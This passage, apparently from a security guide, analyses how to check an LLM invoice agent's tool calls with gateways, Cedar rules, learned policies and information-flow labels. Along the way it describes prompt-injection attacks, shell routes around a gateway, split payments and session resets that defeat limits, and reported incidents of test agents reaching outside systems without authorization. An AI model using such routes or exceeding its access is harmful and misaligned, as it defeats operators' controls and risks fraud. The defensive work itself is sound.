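The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the model had to choose from a list that contained no forbidden tools. This argument is stronger than the test results alone, since 200 tasks without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. But it covers only the choice of tool. The experiment did not measure whether the agents misused permitted tools or whether an attacker could get around the proxy. Uppala also excludes stolen signing keys, poisoned tool descriptions and agents that pass work to others with wider rights.

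*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* illustrates the harm that can remain even with an external check. Its external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records and allowed no loss of files outside the permitted scope in 1,350 trials. The paper calls this a correctness result, not an estimate of robustness. Files within the permitted scope were still lost in 31 of 42 trials with a confused deputy. For example.org, the equivalent would be a fraudulent payment through `pay_invoice`, a tool that any filter would leave on the agent's list.

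Filtering also had mixed effects on ordinary work. On 140 legitimate requests, it raised Llama's success rate from 73.6% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%, compared with the full list and no guidance. The proxy refused no permitted calls, so the changes came from how the models responded to a different list. When no permitted tool could fulfil a request, Llama still called one 71% of the time with the filter in place, so an agent that can't find the right tool may try another, such as `send_mail`.

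The proxy's median delay was 1.5 milliseconds, though the slowest 1% of requests took at least 4.4 milliseconds. Uppala measured requests for the tool list on a single machine, so a gateway across a network would be slower. Even then, the delay is likely to be small compared with a model's response time, which is typically between half a second and 30 seconds.

Later work has found the same unevenness in more models. In July 2026, Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. Among the models that completed the evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. Even a model that refused every attack might fail on others, because eight scenarios are a small sample of what an attacker could write. With Kodathala's gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model, though this again applies only to calls that went through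 the gateway.

### Four places for the check

A developer can build the check into the agent's own code. This is the simplest option, and the check can read the whole conversation. *Governed MCP* (2026) objects that code the agent runs has the same privileges as the check, so it can alter or avoid the check, and hardening the library further doesn't help. This objection is decisive for agents that can run code, but weaker for those that can't. Anderson thought that a system for answering database queries could be secure on an ordinary computer if its users could only send queries and trustworthy people had built it. The invoice agent resembles such a user because it can only call its four tools. If a developer adds a tool that runs commands, the agent can act as a programmer, and the check needs its own process or machine.

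A gateway provides this separation and can apply one set of rules to many agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which is open source and was still in preview in April 2026, sits between the MCP client and the tool servers. It scans tool definitions for hidden instructions and imitation names before the model receives them. It checks each call against written rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval". It also inspects the servers' responses and records every attempted call in a hash-chained log. Microsoft reports that evaluating the rules takes less than a millisecond in its own tests.

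Microsoft says the toolkit fully covers seven of ten common MCP risks and partly covers the other three. One of those three is the "shadow" server, a tool server that someone connects without registering it. This gap is understandable because a gateway can only check traffic that reaches it. The toolkit also comes as libraries for five programming languages. If a developer loaded its checks into the agent's own process, the objection in *Governed MCP* would apply to them.

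The tool's server can also check calls, and every call to the tool reaches it. But *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found authorization checks scattered through the code of MCP servers, some inside individual tools and others in wrappers that covered only some of the tools. Example.org can fix its own payment server, but not an outside company's server.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) makes the gateway responsible for whether an identity may reach a tool, and the system behind the tool responsible for which data that identity may touch. The gateway then doesn't need detailed knowledge of mailboxes and records. Under this division, the payment server would compare account numbers with the supplier register. Example.org could also run this check at the gateway, as long as one of the two reliably does it.

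The last place to put the check is in the operating system or the network. *ClawLess* monitors agents with Berkeley Packet Filter, a Linux facility that runs small checking programs in the kernel, and treats the agent and all the software in its container as untrusted. A check at this level also covers scripts that the agent downloads or writes, which a gateway would miss if they made no tool call. But like SELinux, it can't easily distinguish one supplier's account from another. *Governed MCP* tries to combine the two approaches by moving the gateway into the kernel, but this requires a new operating system, and few companies will replace theirs just to run an invoice agent.

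For most companies, the practical choice is a gateway that enforces rules about tools and arguments, combined with network restrictions that stop the agent from bypassing it. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes five levels. At the lowest level, authorization depends on the agent's own reasoning. A gateway does not check every call and refuse by default until the fourth level. AWS sells such a gateway, but it also warns against keeping the register of approved tools as a document that nothing enforces, a mistake that no product can fix.

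### Routes around the gateway

Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent runtimes, the programs that run the model and carry out its calls. Both runtimes had built-in tools for shell commands, files and web access. While these tools were enabled, the model used them to perform the sensitive action without ever going through the gateway.

The same could happen at example.org. Suppose a developer gives the invoice agent a shell so it can unpack attachments. If the payment server accepts connections from the agent's machine, a shell command can reach the server directly. The gateway's rules remain correct, but the gateway never receives the call, so its log contains nothing unusual.

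One remedy is to make the tools reachable only through the gateway. In *Mandato*, tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which must prove its identity with a certificate. Kodathala's gateway also keeps the passwords and keys for the tools, so the agent's machine has none to misuse. Either measure would prevent the shell from making payments.

If the agent's machine has open internet access, a command can still send suppliers' bank details to any address without passing through an example.org server that could block it. The network therefore has to block all outgoing connections except those to the gateway and, if the model runs elsewhere, to the model. Kodathala offers a deployment of this kind, along with a program that checks the runtime's configuration for overlapping tools. A firewall at example.org does not affect tools that run on the model provider's servers, so the operator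 has to switch those off or accept that the gateway won't check them.

Three accounts from the summer of 2026 show how such boundaries fail in practice. All describe cybersecurity tests of models with reduced safeguards, in which agents reached outside systems without authorization. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its test environments had no direct internet access but could reach a shared package service that did, and no sufficient boundary separated the two. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three other incidents to a third party's test environment, where internet access had been left open by mistake. Anthropic had largely relied on that environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model was deliberately given internet access, so there was no network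 boundary to stop it.

Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked applies well to OpenAI's case. The package service was exempt from the rule against internet access, so it was part of the security system and had to withstand the agents as well as any gateway would. Example.org should look for services with similar exemptions that its agent can reach, such as a file converter that can fetch web pages.

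Anthropic now requires its outside testers to block internet access by default and verify the block before every evaluation. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the keys for it stay outside the test environment. In a follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. These were demanding tests of hacking ability, and an invoice agent may never behave this way. But if a developer's own audits can miss such behaviour, a customer can't rely on them to decide which boundaries to leave out.

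### When allow and deny are both wrong

One drawback of moving the check outside the model is that the gateway has less information than the model about why a call is happening. *Kairos* (2026) argues that whether an action is authorized often depends on where its data came from and what the user intended. A monitor can only estimate the data's origin, and nobody can fully specify the user's intent in advance. A monitor that can only allow or deny calls will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

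Kodathala's results include an example close to Ana's. On a set of banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, the gateway blocked all seven calls that the attackers induced. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, which is the kind of error to expect from a rule about known accounts. A defence that marks untrusted text for the model let two attacks succeed. These numbers are very small.

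*Kairos* proposes to hold uncertain actions instead. The monitor can keep file changes in a separate staging area until it has checked them. A message or payment to an outsider cannot be undone once sent, so the monitor has to delay it. Example.org's gateway could hold the payment to B-9002 while the clerk phones the supplier, then release or cancel it. The agent would not have to repeat the tool call, but the clerk would still have to phone the supplier, and the supplier would have to wait for its money.

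## Rules that judge one tool call at a time

A gateway can hold a payment, but the decision point behind it needs a rule exact enough to return allow or deny. The simplest rules use only the caller, the tool and the arguments of the current call. They are quick to evaluate and fairly easy to read, and for a payment tool they prevent a lot of damage. But some harm shows up only across several calls or in the meaning of a text.

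### A 5,000-euro limit in Cedar

AWS uses Cedar, its open-source policy language, in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. An administrator attaches rules to an AgentCore gateway, which checks every tool call against them. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope and a condition. The scope names the principal (the user or program making the request), the action (the tool) and the resource (the gateway). The condition can also refer to the context, which includes the call's arguments.

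Suppose example.org wants its invoice agent to pay at most 5,000 euros at a time. Two rules would do it, shown here with the gateway's identifier shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_invoice",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"invoice-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "invoice-agent" &&
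  context.input.amount_eur <= 5000
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_invoice",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount_eur > 5000 };
```

Cedar reaches its decision as follows:

1. If any `forbid` rule matches the request, the answer is deny.
2. If no `forbid` rule matches and at least one `permit` rule does, the answer is allow.
3. If no rule matches at all, the answer is deny.

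When the agent asks to pay 1,800 euros, only the `permit` rule matches, so the gateway forwards the call. When it asks to pay 7,000 euros, the `forbid` rule matches, so the gateway refuses the call.

The `permit` rule alone would also have blocked the 7,000-euro payment, because Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. The `forbid` rule guards against later changes. If a colleague adds a rule that lets every finance agent use every payment tool, that rule would permit the payment, and only the `forbid` rule would still block it. The limit applies to the agent no matter who starts it, and Ana may have a lower limit of her own.

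The rule reads the username from a claim in the caller's login token and the amount from the call's arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model cannot alter such a claim but does supply the arguments. The rule can still limit the amount safely, because the payment server pays exactly the figure in the call. The rule could not rely on an argument such as `approved_by_ana`, since the model could fill in "true".

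The limit does not stop the payment to account B-9002, because 1,840 euros is well under 5,000. Example.org could list the permitted accounts in the rule, but someone would have to edit the rule every time a supplier changed banks. Having the payment server check the account against the supplier register is less work.

### Looking for mistakes in the rules

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so the same request always gets the same answer under the same rules. This also lets software translate the rules into logical formulas and search them for errors. AWS gives the example of a rule whose author wrote "and" instead of "or", so that it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", which is impossible. In another example, one rule permits small refunds to gold customers and a second forbids them, so the first has no effect. AgentCore runs this analysis when an administrator attaches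 rules to a gateway, and rejects the change if it finds such an error.

The analysis can also compare an old set of rules with a new one. In AWS's example, a shop gives bulk discounts except on limited editions. An administrator changes the exception so that it covers only limited editions in orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the comparison reports the new rule as more permissive, even though the change looks like an extra restriction.

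Formal analysis can't tell whether a rule matches what the company wanted. For example, AWS's documentation sets out to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its sample rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule is consistent, and only someone who compared it with the stated requirement would notice the error.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent makes three payments of 3,000 euros, each under the limit. Cedar evaluates each payment without any record of the others, so 9,000 euros leave the account. A thief could arrange this with three invoices, and an agent might do it unprompted by splitting a payment that the gateway had refused. To prevent this, Example.org needs to keep a running total of payments.

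InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, a rule language that AWS released around the end of July 2026. Its rules can include conditions on what the agent has already done. With a limit of 5,000 euros in 24 hours, the first payment would pass, but the second would fail because it would bring the total to 6,000.

A rule that caps total spending can fail if it counts only completed transfers. InfoQ repeats an AWS example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, under a $5,000 cap. None has completed when the rule checks the total, so it allows all three. Counting requested transfers instead would block the third.

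In AgentCore, the total covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session, so these limits won't stop a determined caller. If the agent's own software picks the identifier, the limit is discretionary for the agent, even if the rule looks strict. AWS's *Temporal policies* says that changing such a rule also ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. For a firm limit, example.org should keep the total in the payment server, which receives every payment.

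Keeping running totals requires storing the history and protecting it from tampering, and evaluation can slow down as the history grows. Rules that use history also lose Cedar's formal analysis. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS built a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

Suppose a developer gives the agent a general shell tool, `run_command`, whose only argument is a line of text for the operating system to execute. A rule can compare the text with a list of exact commands, but the agent then gains little from having a shell. If the rule accepts looser patterns, the developer has to anticipate every way of writing a harmful command, including scripts that download other scripts. The remedy is a narrower tool. If the agent needs to open attachments, the developer could provide `unpack_attachment`, which takes a message number that a rule can easily check and returns the files.

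**A free-text argument.** A rule for `send_mail` can restrict the address to the supplier register and limit the length of the message. It can also search the body for account numbers, but it will miss any that the model has spelled out in words. A narrower tool again helps with routine messages, such as a `confirm_payment` tool that could take an invoice number and send a fixed text. For messages that the agent has to compose, example.org needs more context, such as where the information came from.

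A tool call can comply with every rule and still serve a harmful purpose. For example, a supplier sends an invoice for goods it never delivered, and the agent pays 1,840 euros to the account on file. The rules allow the principal, tool, amount and account. The gateway would need the purchase order and the delivery record to block the payment, and if those are forged too, no rule about the payment will catch the fraud.

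### Writing rules by hand or with a model

Example.org can write rules for four tools by hand in an afternoon. It can also describe the rules in English and have AgentCore use a language model to draft them in Cedar, all before the first payment. AgentCore then checks the drafts against the tools' definitions and with formal analysis.

Handwritten rules suit the invoice agent because its task hardly changes. A general assistant might summarise mail and then book a flight, and rules broad enough to cover both tasks would allow too much during each. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) therefore has a language model write new rules for each task. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes `allow` and `forbid` rules over tool names and arguments. Ordinary code checks each call against these rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.

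An agent often learns what it needs only along the way, so the rules have to change during the task. After a tool call, the model first decides whether an update might be necessary, without seeing the tool's result. If it thinks so, it reads the result and proposes new rules. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, compares the two sets. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the old rules *P* allow and *A*(*P′*) the set that the new rules allow. If

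*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

the update only removes permissions, and it takes effect automatically. Any other update needs approval. An attacker who deceives the model therefore can't extend the agent's permissions unless the approver also agrees.

Ana's request is hard for this scheme to handle because it doesn't name any payments. After `read_mail`, the model would probably propose payments to both A-7001 and B-9002. The solver would classify both as expansions, but it can't tell which one is fraudulent. Approving expansions automatically would pay the thief, and refusing them automatically would leave the honest supplier unpaid, so Ana or a colleague would have to decide. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern that hostile tool results could lead the update step to relax the rules.

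An organisation can add fixed rules that Progent applies before the task's rules. A payment limit among these fixed rules also has to be a `forbid` rule. If example.org only wrote a rule allowing payments up to 5,000 euros, a payment of 7,000 euros would match no fixed rule, and Progent would check it against the task's rules instead.

### Learning rules from past runs

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from what an agent does during a trial period, assuming that nobody attacks it in that time. The software groups similar tool inputs and turns each group into a text pattern, and a language model merges the drafts. It also records normal working hours, normal processing times and the order in which the agent used its tools. After the trial, it treats a call outside these bounds as a violation.

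*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets users write their own rules in a small language or by filling in forms. A client in the agent's code sends each tool call to a central server. The server can apply rules on attributes such as the agent's role, the tool, its arguments and the session's history, ask a language model, or refer the call to a person. Luo and colleagues call this mandatory access control, but that is doubtful for an agent that can execute code, because the client runs alongside the agent.

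The three papers report very different amounts of evidence:

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Task success | Legitimate work refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 1.0%, against 39.9% without it | "Maintained" | No separate rate |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 3.9%, against 70.3% without it | "Comparable" | No separate rate |
| AgentGuardian | Two applications, 80 ordinary and 20 misleading inputs | 10% (2 of 20) | No overall rate; 6 of 80 ordinary tasks failed through the model's own errors | 10% (8 of 80) |
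| AgentGuard | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Progent's results are the strongest, but the solver contributes less to them than one might expect. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore show that the model, GPT-4o, mostly wrote sensible rules. Its first set of rules, written before it had read any hostile text, already cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, though Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer was security-conscious.

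Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Ana would probably see a higher share, because her payments become known only through the mail. After a refusal, Progent also sends the agent a default message to "try other tools or arguments", which helps with honest mistakes but could encourage an agent to split a payment.

Shi and colleagues don't claim that Progent stops attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, so they left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. The fake invoice from a real supplier is the same kind of attack. On Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks completely, because the people who wrote the rules knew which tools to trust.

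The benefit is smaller with models that already resist injection. AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, succeeded 6.8% of the time without a defence and 0.5% of the time with Progent. That reduction may still be worthwhile for payments.

AgentGuardian's test is too small for a firm conclusion. Two misses in 20 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 32%. Abaev and colleagues also give no rate for the same agents without AgentGuardian. If the refusals and the model's own failures don't overlap, the agents completed 66 of the 80 ordinary tasks. About half of the refusals involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest involved legitimate sequences of steps that did not occur in the trial period.

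AgentGuard may work well, but Luo and colleagues only describe the software and compare features, which doesn't show how many attacks it stops.

### Why learned rules inherit gaps

AgentGuardian's refusals of unfamiliar sequences follow from how it learns. If a legitimate kind of task makes up a share *f* of all tasks, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent runs is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If a task comes up once in a hundred runs, there is about a 55% chance that the 60 runs Abaev and colleagues used for each application would miss it. The learned rules would then probably refuse the task when it did come up. Example.org might run its trial in March and find in December that the agent can't pay a supplier who bills once a year.

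One of AgentGuardian's sample rules has a gap of this kind. It lets a research agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, and in one folder only files whose names start with "ai" and end with "-2025", matching the hours and names in the trial. The rule would refuse files from 2026 in that folder, and an employee who started work at 07:00 couldn't have the agent read any files until 07:33.

Learned rules can also be too permissive. With ten sample runs, one of AgentGuardian's patterns accepted almost any text. With 60, the pattern was much stricter, but it still described what inputs look like, which is a poor guide to what example.org has approved. After seeing A-7001 and A-7014, the software might accept any account that starts with "A-70", including one opened by a thief. A bad payment during the trial would also become part of the rule. Abaev and colleagues suggest dropping rare inputs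 or having staff review them. Dropping them leaves larger gaps in what the rules cover, and reviewing them thoroughly is close to writing the rules by hand.

Learning is still useful for a first draft. The logs show tasks that nobody thought to mention, and an administrator can then decide which of them the agent should be doing.

### Asking another language model

A language model can judge things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether an email indirectly reveals a bank account. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes conditions that use a guardrail's score for unsafe content or for signs of a prompt attack. The rule that compares the score with a threshold is deterministic, so the same score always gives the same decision. But the score itself can be wrong, and an attacker can try to write text that gets a safe score.

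Shi and colleagues compared Progent with three detectors trained to recognise prompt injection, and found that all three missed many attacks on AgentDojo and raised many false alarms. Progent is their own system, so the comparison is not neutral. But even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For example, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would raise about ten false alarms and probably one true one among 200 payments with one fraud. That many false alarms would add to Ana's consent fatigue.

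Fixed rules add almost no delay, and most of their cost is paying staff to write and update them. Having a model judge every call adds a fee and the wait for another model response each time. Progent makes the final decision without a model, but it still calls one once at the start of a task and up to twice after each tool call.

Example.org can limit the harm from the model's mistakes by allowing it only to refuse calls or refer them to a person. A payment then has to pass both the fixed rules and the model's check. Even if an attacker deceives the model, the agent can't pay more than 5,000 euros at a time.

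## Rules that follow where information came from

The 5,000-euro limit allows the payment to B-9002, the account from the email. Suppose instead that the clerk had confirmed B-9002 by phone and Ana had typed it into her request. The agent would send the same call, so a rule that checks each call on its own cannot distinguish the two cases, which differ only in where the account number came from.

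For payments, example.org can avoid this problem by checking the account against the supplier register, but many other calls have no such record to check against. For example, a supplier might write to ask for the bank details of a competitor that also sells to example.org. The agent is allowed to call `lookup_supplier`, and it is allowed to call `send_mail` because the supplier's address is on file. Each call is harmless by itself, and the harm comes from passing the competitor's bank details from the first to the second.

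Information-flow control was designed for such cases. It labels data at the source, carries the labels along as programs use the data, and checks them before a sensitive operation.

### Levels of secrecy and integrity

The Bell-LaPadula model from the early 1970s protects secrets. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), in which Kenneth Biba added a counterpart for integrity, states the older model in two conditions. Let *sl*(*x*) be the secrecy level of *x*. A subject *s* may

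- read an object *o* only if *sl*(*o*) ≤ *sl*(*s*)
- write to *o* only if *sl*(*s*) ≤ *sl*(*o*)

The second condition stops Jordan's Trojan horse, which ran at Doe's level and tried to write to a lower-level file. Together, the conditions let information move only upwards even if a program misbehaves, which is useful when nobody can predict an agent's next call.

Suppose example.org labels its supplier records "confidential" and everyone outside "public". The agent needs the confidential level to look up an account, so it can't write to a public address. This keeps the competitor's details inside, but it also prevents the agent from sending payment confirmations to suppliers.

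These conditions don't help against a false account number. The email is public, so the agent may read it and may even copy it into confidential records. Biba was concerned with whether data can be relied on. In his model, an object's integrity level *il* depends on how much damage tampering with it could do, and both conditions are reversed:

- read only if *il*(*s*) ≤ *il*(*o*)
- write only if *il*(*o*) ≤ *il*(*s*)

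A third condition covers one program calling another, as an agent does when it uses a tool. Program *s*₁ may call *s*₂ only if *il*(*s*₂) ≤ *il*(*s*₁). Biba called this version strict integrity. If example.org puts incoming mail at the level "outside" and both the agent and the payment server at the higher level "checked", the agent can't read the mail.

The low-water-mark policy is more forgiving. A subject may read anything, but its integrity falls to the level of what it reads:

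*il′*(*s*) = min(*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*))

The conditions for writing and calling then apply to the new level. After the agent reads one email, its level is min(checked, outside), which is "outside". Calling the payment server requires checked ≤ outside, which is false, so the system refuses the call.

Biba proved that data cannot climb under this policy. If information passes from an object *o*₁ through any series of programs and files to an object *o*ₙ₊₁, then

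*il*(*o*ₙ₊₁) ≤ *il*(*o*₁)

When the first program reads *o*₁, it falls to the level of *o*₁ or below, and it can then write only at or below its new level. Each later program in the chain falls in the same way when it reads the previous program's output. The proof holds whatever the email's wording, and it covers the route through example.org's second agent, which answers suppliers' questions.

A subject's level never rises again, so a program can cut itself off from files it needs until it is restarted. MITRE's paper itself calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable". Restarting wouldn't help Ana much, because a new agent would again have to read an email before it could pay an invoice.

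Biba's third option, the ring policy, keeps levels fixed and lets subjects read anything. It restricts only what they write and call.

| Policy | May the agent read supplier mail? | May it pay afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | No | Yes, but it has no invoices |
| Low-water mark | Yes | No |
| Ring | Yes | Yes, including to B-9002 |

Under the ring policy, each program has to check the data it reads. For an agent, this hands the job back to the model.

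Another version only records the lowest integrity level that could have influenced each object, without blocking anything. These records could help an auditor choose which of a general assistant's actions to review. They would help less with the invoice agent, because they would mark practically every payment as low-integrity.

*Access Control*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, points out that integrity differs from secrecy because a program can introduce bad data without reading any, but can't leak a secret it has never read. A model that gets one digit of an account number wrong would send money to a stranger, even if every label were correct. Checking the value itself catches this mistake more reliably than checking its origin.

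### SEAgent's graph and rules

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues published SEAgent, which they built to apply such rules to agents. It keeps a directed graph of users, agents, tools and document databases, with arrows showing where information has passed from one to another. Before each tool call, a decision engine checks the graph for forbidden paths.

Every tool has five labels. Three describe the operation: whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive it is. The other two describe its result, which can be "trusted" or "unfiltered" and "general" or "personal". Agents have an integrity label, and databases have labels for integrity and privacy. For example.org, the labels might look like this:

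| Tool | Object | Action | Sensitivity | Integrity of result | Privacy of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | external | read | high | unfiltered | personal |
| `lookup_supplier` | local | read | high | trusted | personal |
| `pay_invoice` | external | execute | high | trusted | general |
| `send_mail` | external | execute | moderate | trusted | general |

The mail and payments rows match the labels Ji and colleagues gave comparable tools. The register row assumes suppliers can't edit their own records.

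SEAgent borrows from the rule syntax of SELinux, with its types and permissions, but a rule describes a path instead of a single access. A simplified rule for example.org could be:

```
Goal  deny
Path  tool:$A -> * -> tool:pay_invoice
Rule  A.object == "EXTERNAL" AND A.integrity == "UNFILTERED"
```

The star stands for whatever lies between the two tools. Ji and colleagues' own rule is broader and blocks any writing or executing tool of moderate or high sensitivity once unfiltered external data can reach it. A second rule stops sensitive personal data from flowing into an email, which would keep the competitor's bank details inside example.org. Two more rules cover untrusted documents and untrusted agents.

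On Monday, the system would handle Ana's request as follows:

1. Her request starts a round, and the graph contains Ana, the agent and an arrow from her to it.
2. The agent calls `read_mail`. SEAgent adds the call to the graph with its arguments. No rule matches, so the call runs, and its result adds an arrow back to the agent.
3. The agent calls `lookup_supplier`. This tool only reads, so the call runs too.
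4. The agent calls `pay_invoice` for 1,840 euros to A-7001. The graph now has a path from `read_mail` through the agent to `pay_invoice`, and SEAgent refuses the call.

The engine sorts its rules from most to least specific and applies the first one that matches. If that rule's goal is "ask", the user sees the path and chooses to refuse the call, allow it once or always allow that pattern. If no rule matches, the engine allows the call.

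At the end of a round, SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context. If it kept the graph, a web search in the morning could block an unrelated action in the afternoon. It clears the context too because a hostile instruction could otherwise stay there without any record of its origin. For tasks that need earlier data, SEAgent stores every user request and tool result with its source. At the start of the next round, a language model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores each one to the context and its source to the graph. The model can return only entry numbers, so it may choose the wrong entries, but it can't rewrite an email or pass it off as a request from Ana.

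### SEAgent's results

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an agent that had no defence and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps tools apart and connects them through a central hub. They used AgentDojo and two other public tests. InjecAgent contains attacks through tool results, and they added attacks through a document database. API-Bank contains ordinary tasks, and for one experiment they rewrote each conversation as a single request.

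| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent with hostile documents, successful attacks | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| Rewritten API-Bank, correct with one tool | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Rewritten API-Bank, correct with two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Rewritten API-Bank, correct with three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
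| Original API-Bank with SEAgent's memory, correct on average | 72.97% | Not tested | 68.29% |

On the rewritten tasks, SEAgent wrongly refused two calls, both when the agent tried to record health data or book an appointment after looking something up in Wikipedia. On the two-tool tasks alone, IsolateGPT wrongly flagged 18.31%.

Ji and colleagues call the average loss with the memory module modest, but performance on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, which they don't explain. The other groups of tasks did slightly or clearly better than without a defence. Ana's work would often take several rounds, such as when she asks for a list of invoices and then tells the agent which ones to pay, so it would depend on this module.

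### How far the zeros go

The 0% on AgentDojo is believable, but an agent that refused every sensitive call after reading outside text would get the same score. Ji and colleagues do not report, in their results or appendices, how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks SEAgent completed, so readers cannot tell how much legitimate work it blocks. Their labels suggest that it would block some ordinary email tasks. In AgentDojo's office tasks, reading the inbox is labeled as returning unfiltered external data and sending an email as a moderately sensitive action, so SEAgent would refuse any task that involves reading a message and answering it.

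API-Bank rarely tests the rule against unfiltered external data, because many of its tools work on local data such as calendars and alarms. In the two Wikipedia cases where the rule did apply, it blocked legitimate work.

The appendices contain the labels, the grammar for rules and an argument for the security of the memory module, but no test against an attacker who knows the rules. Such tests matter a great deal for defences that rely on a model's judgement. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) mentions GPT-Red, an automated attacker from OpenAI that consistently got past the defences of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But SEAgent's rules are fixed, so an attacker couldn't get past them with better wording and would have to find a path that no rule describes.

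SEAgent allows any path that no rule matches, whereas Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. For example, Ji and colleagues label a terminal tool "local" and "unfiltered". If a command in that terminal fetched a web page, hostile text could reach the agent, but the rule about external sources would not match and a payment could go through. An administrator can add a rule for this case, but only if someone has thought of it.

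The published algorithm may have another gap, because it compares a pattern only with paths that have the same number of nodes. Read literally, a pattern with one star covers the three-node path from `read_mail` through the invoice agent to `pay_invoice`. If the email first reaches the agent that answers suppliers' questions, the path has four nodes and would not match. Ji and colleagues say that the star also covers indirect routes, so their software may let it stand for any number of nodes. Example.org would have to test this before relying on it.

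The option to always allow a pattern has the same weakness as any "always allow" button. SEAgent stores Ana's exception as a very specific rule, which takes precedence over more general ones. The rule describes the path, and Ji and colleagues don't suggest that it also records the account number. An organisation that wants mandatory control has to use "deny" or remove the "always allow" option.

Labels don't change while SEAgent runs. Ji and colleagues argue that this keeps decisions predictable and easy to audit, but it also means a tool's label applies to everything the tool returns. For example, `lookup_supplier` returns an account number that the clerk has checked, and may also return notes that the supplier wrote. If the tool is labelled "trusted", a hostile note is treated as trusted too.

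There is less evidence on groups of agents. Ji and colleagues test the confused deputy with a single case, in which a web-browsing agent from an unknown developer asks another agent to unlock a door. SEAgent blocks the call because the first agent is unfiltered and the lock is highly sensitive. This shows that the rule can work, but not how often it does. Their larger experiment had 30 travel tasks with nine agents and 30 mortgage tasks with five. A language model simulated the tools from descriptions, so the researchers left out labels and enforcement. SEAgent completed somewhat more of the tasks than a plain system, and its checks took only a few milliseconds. These results measure the software's overhead, but not how well it protects agents or how much work its rules would have blocked.

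### One label for the whole context

In step 4, SEAgent blocked a correct payment. It would also block every other payment that followed supplier mail in the same round, because the arrow from `read_mail` to the agent doesn't record what the agent took from the email. The job of Ana's agent is to read mail and then make payments.

This coarseness has a technical cause. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value. If the program computes *c* from *a* and *b*, then *c* gets the labels of both, and a copy of *a* keeps only the label of *a*. A language model mixes its inputs in ways that nobody can follow yet. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that its output has to carry the labels of everything it received:

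label(output) = label(*x*₁) ∪ label(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ label(*x*ₙ)

After a few tool calls, every new value carries every label, and rules can no longer separate clean values from doubtful ones. The same paper calls this label explosion. As a remedy, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes recording how much each input contributed to a value, not just whether it did. The gateway would then need a threshold, and a thief could stay below it by contributing only a short account number.

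Clearing the context between rounds helps in some cases. Ana could ask for a list of invoices in one round, then tell the agent to pay INV-2041 to A-7001 in the next. SEAgent allows the payment if the memory module doesn't retrieve the email. If she only writes "pay the first one", the module has to retrieve the result of `read_mail`, and SEAgent refuses again. If she copies B-9002 from the list into her request, the thief's number is treated as Ana's own input because nothing links it to the email.

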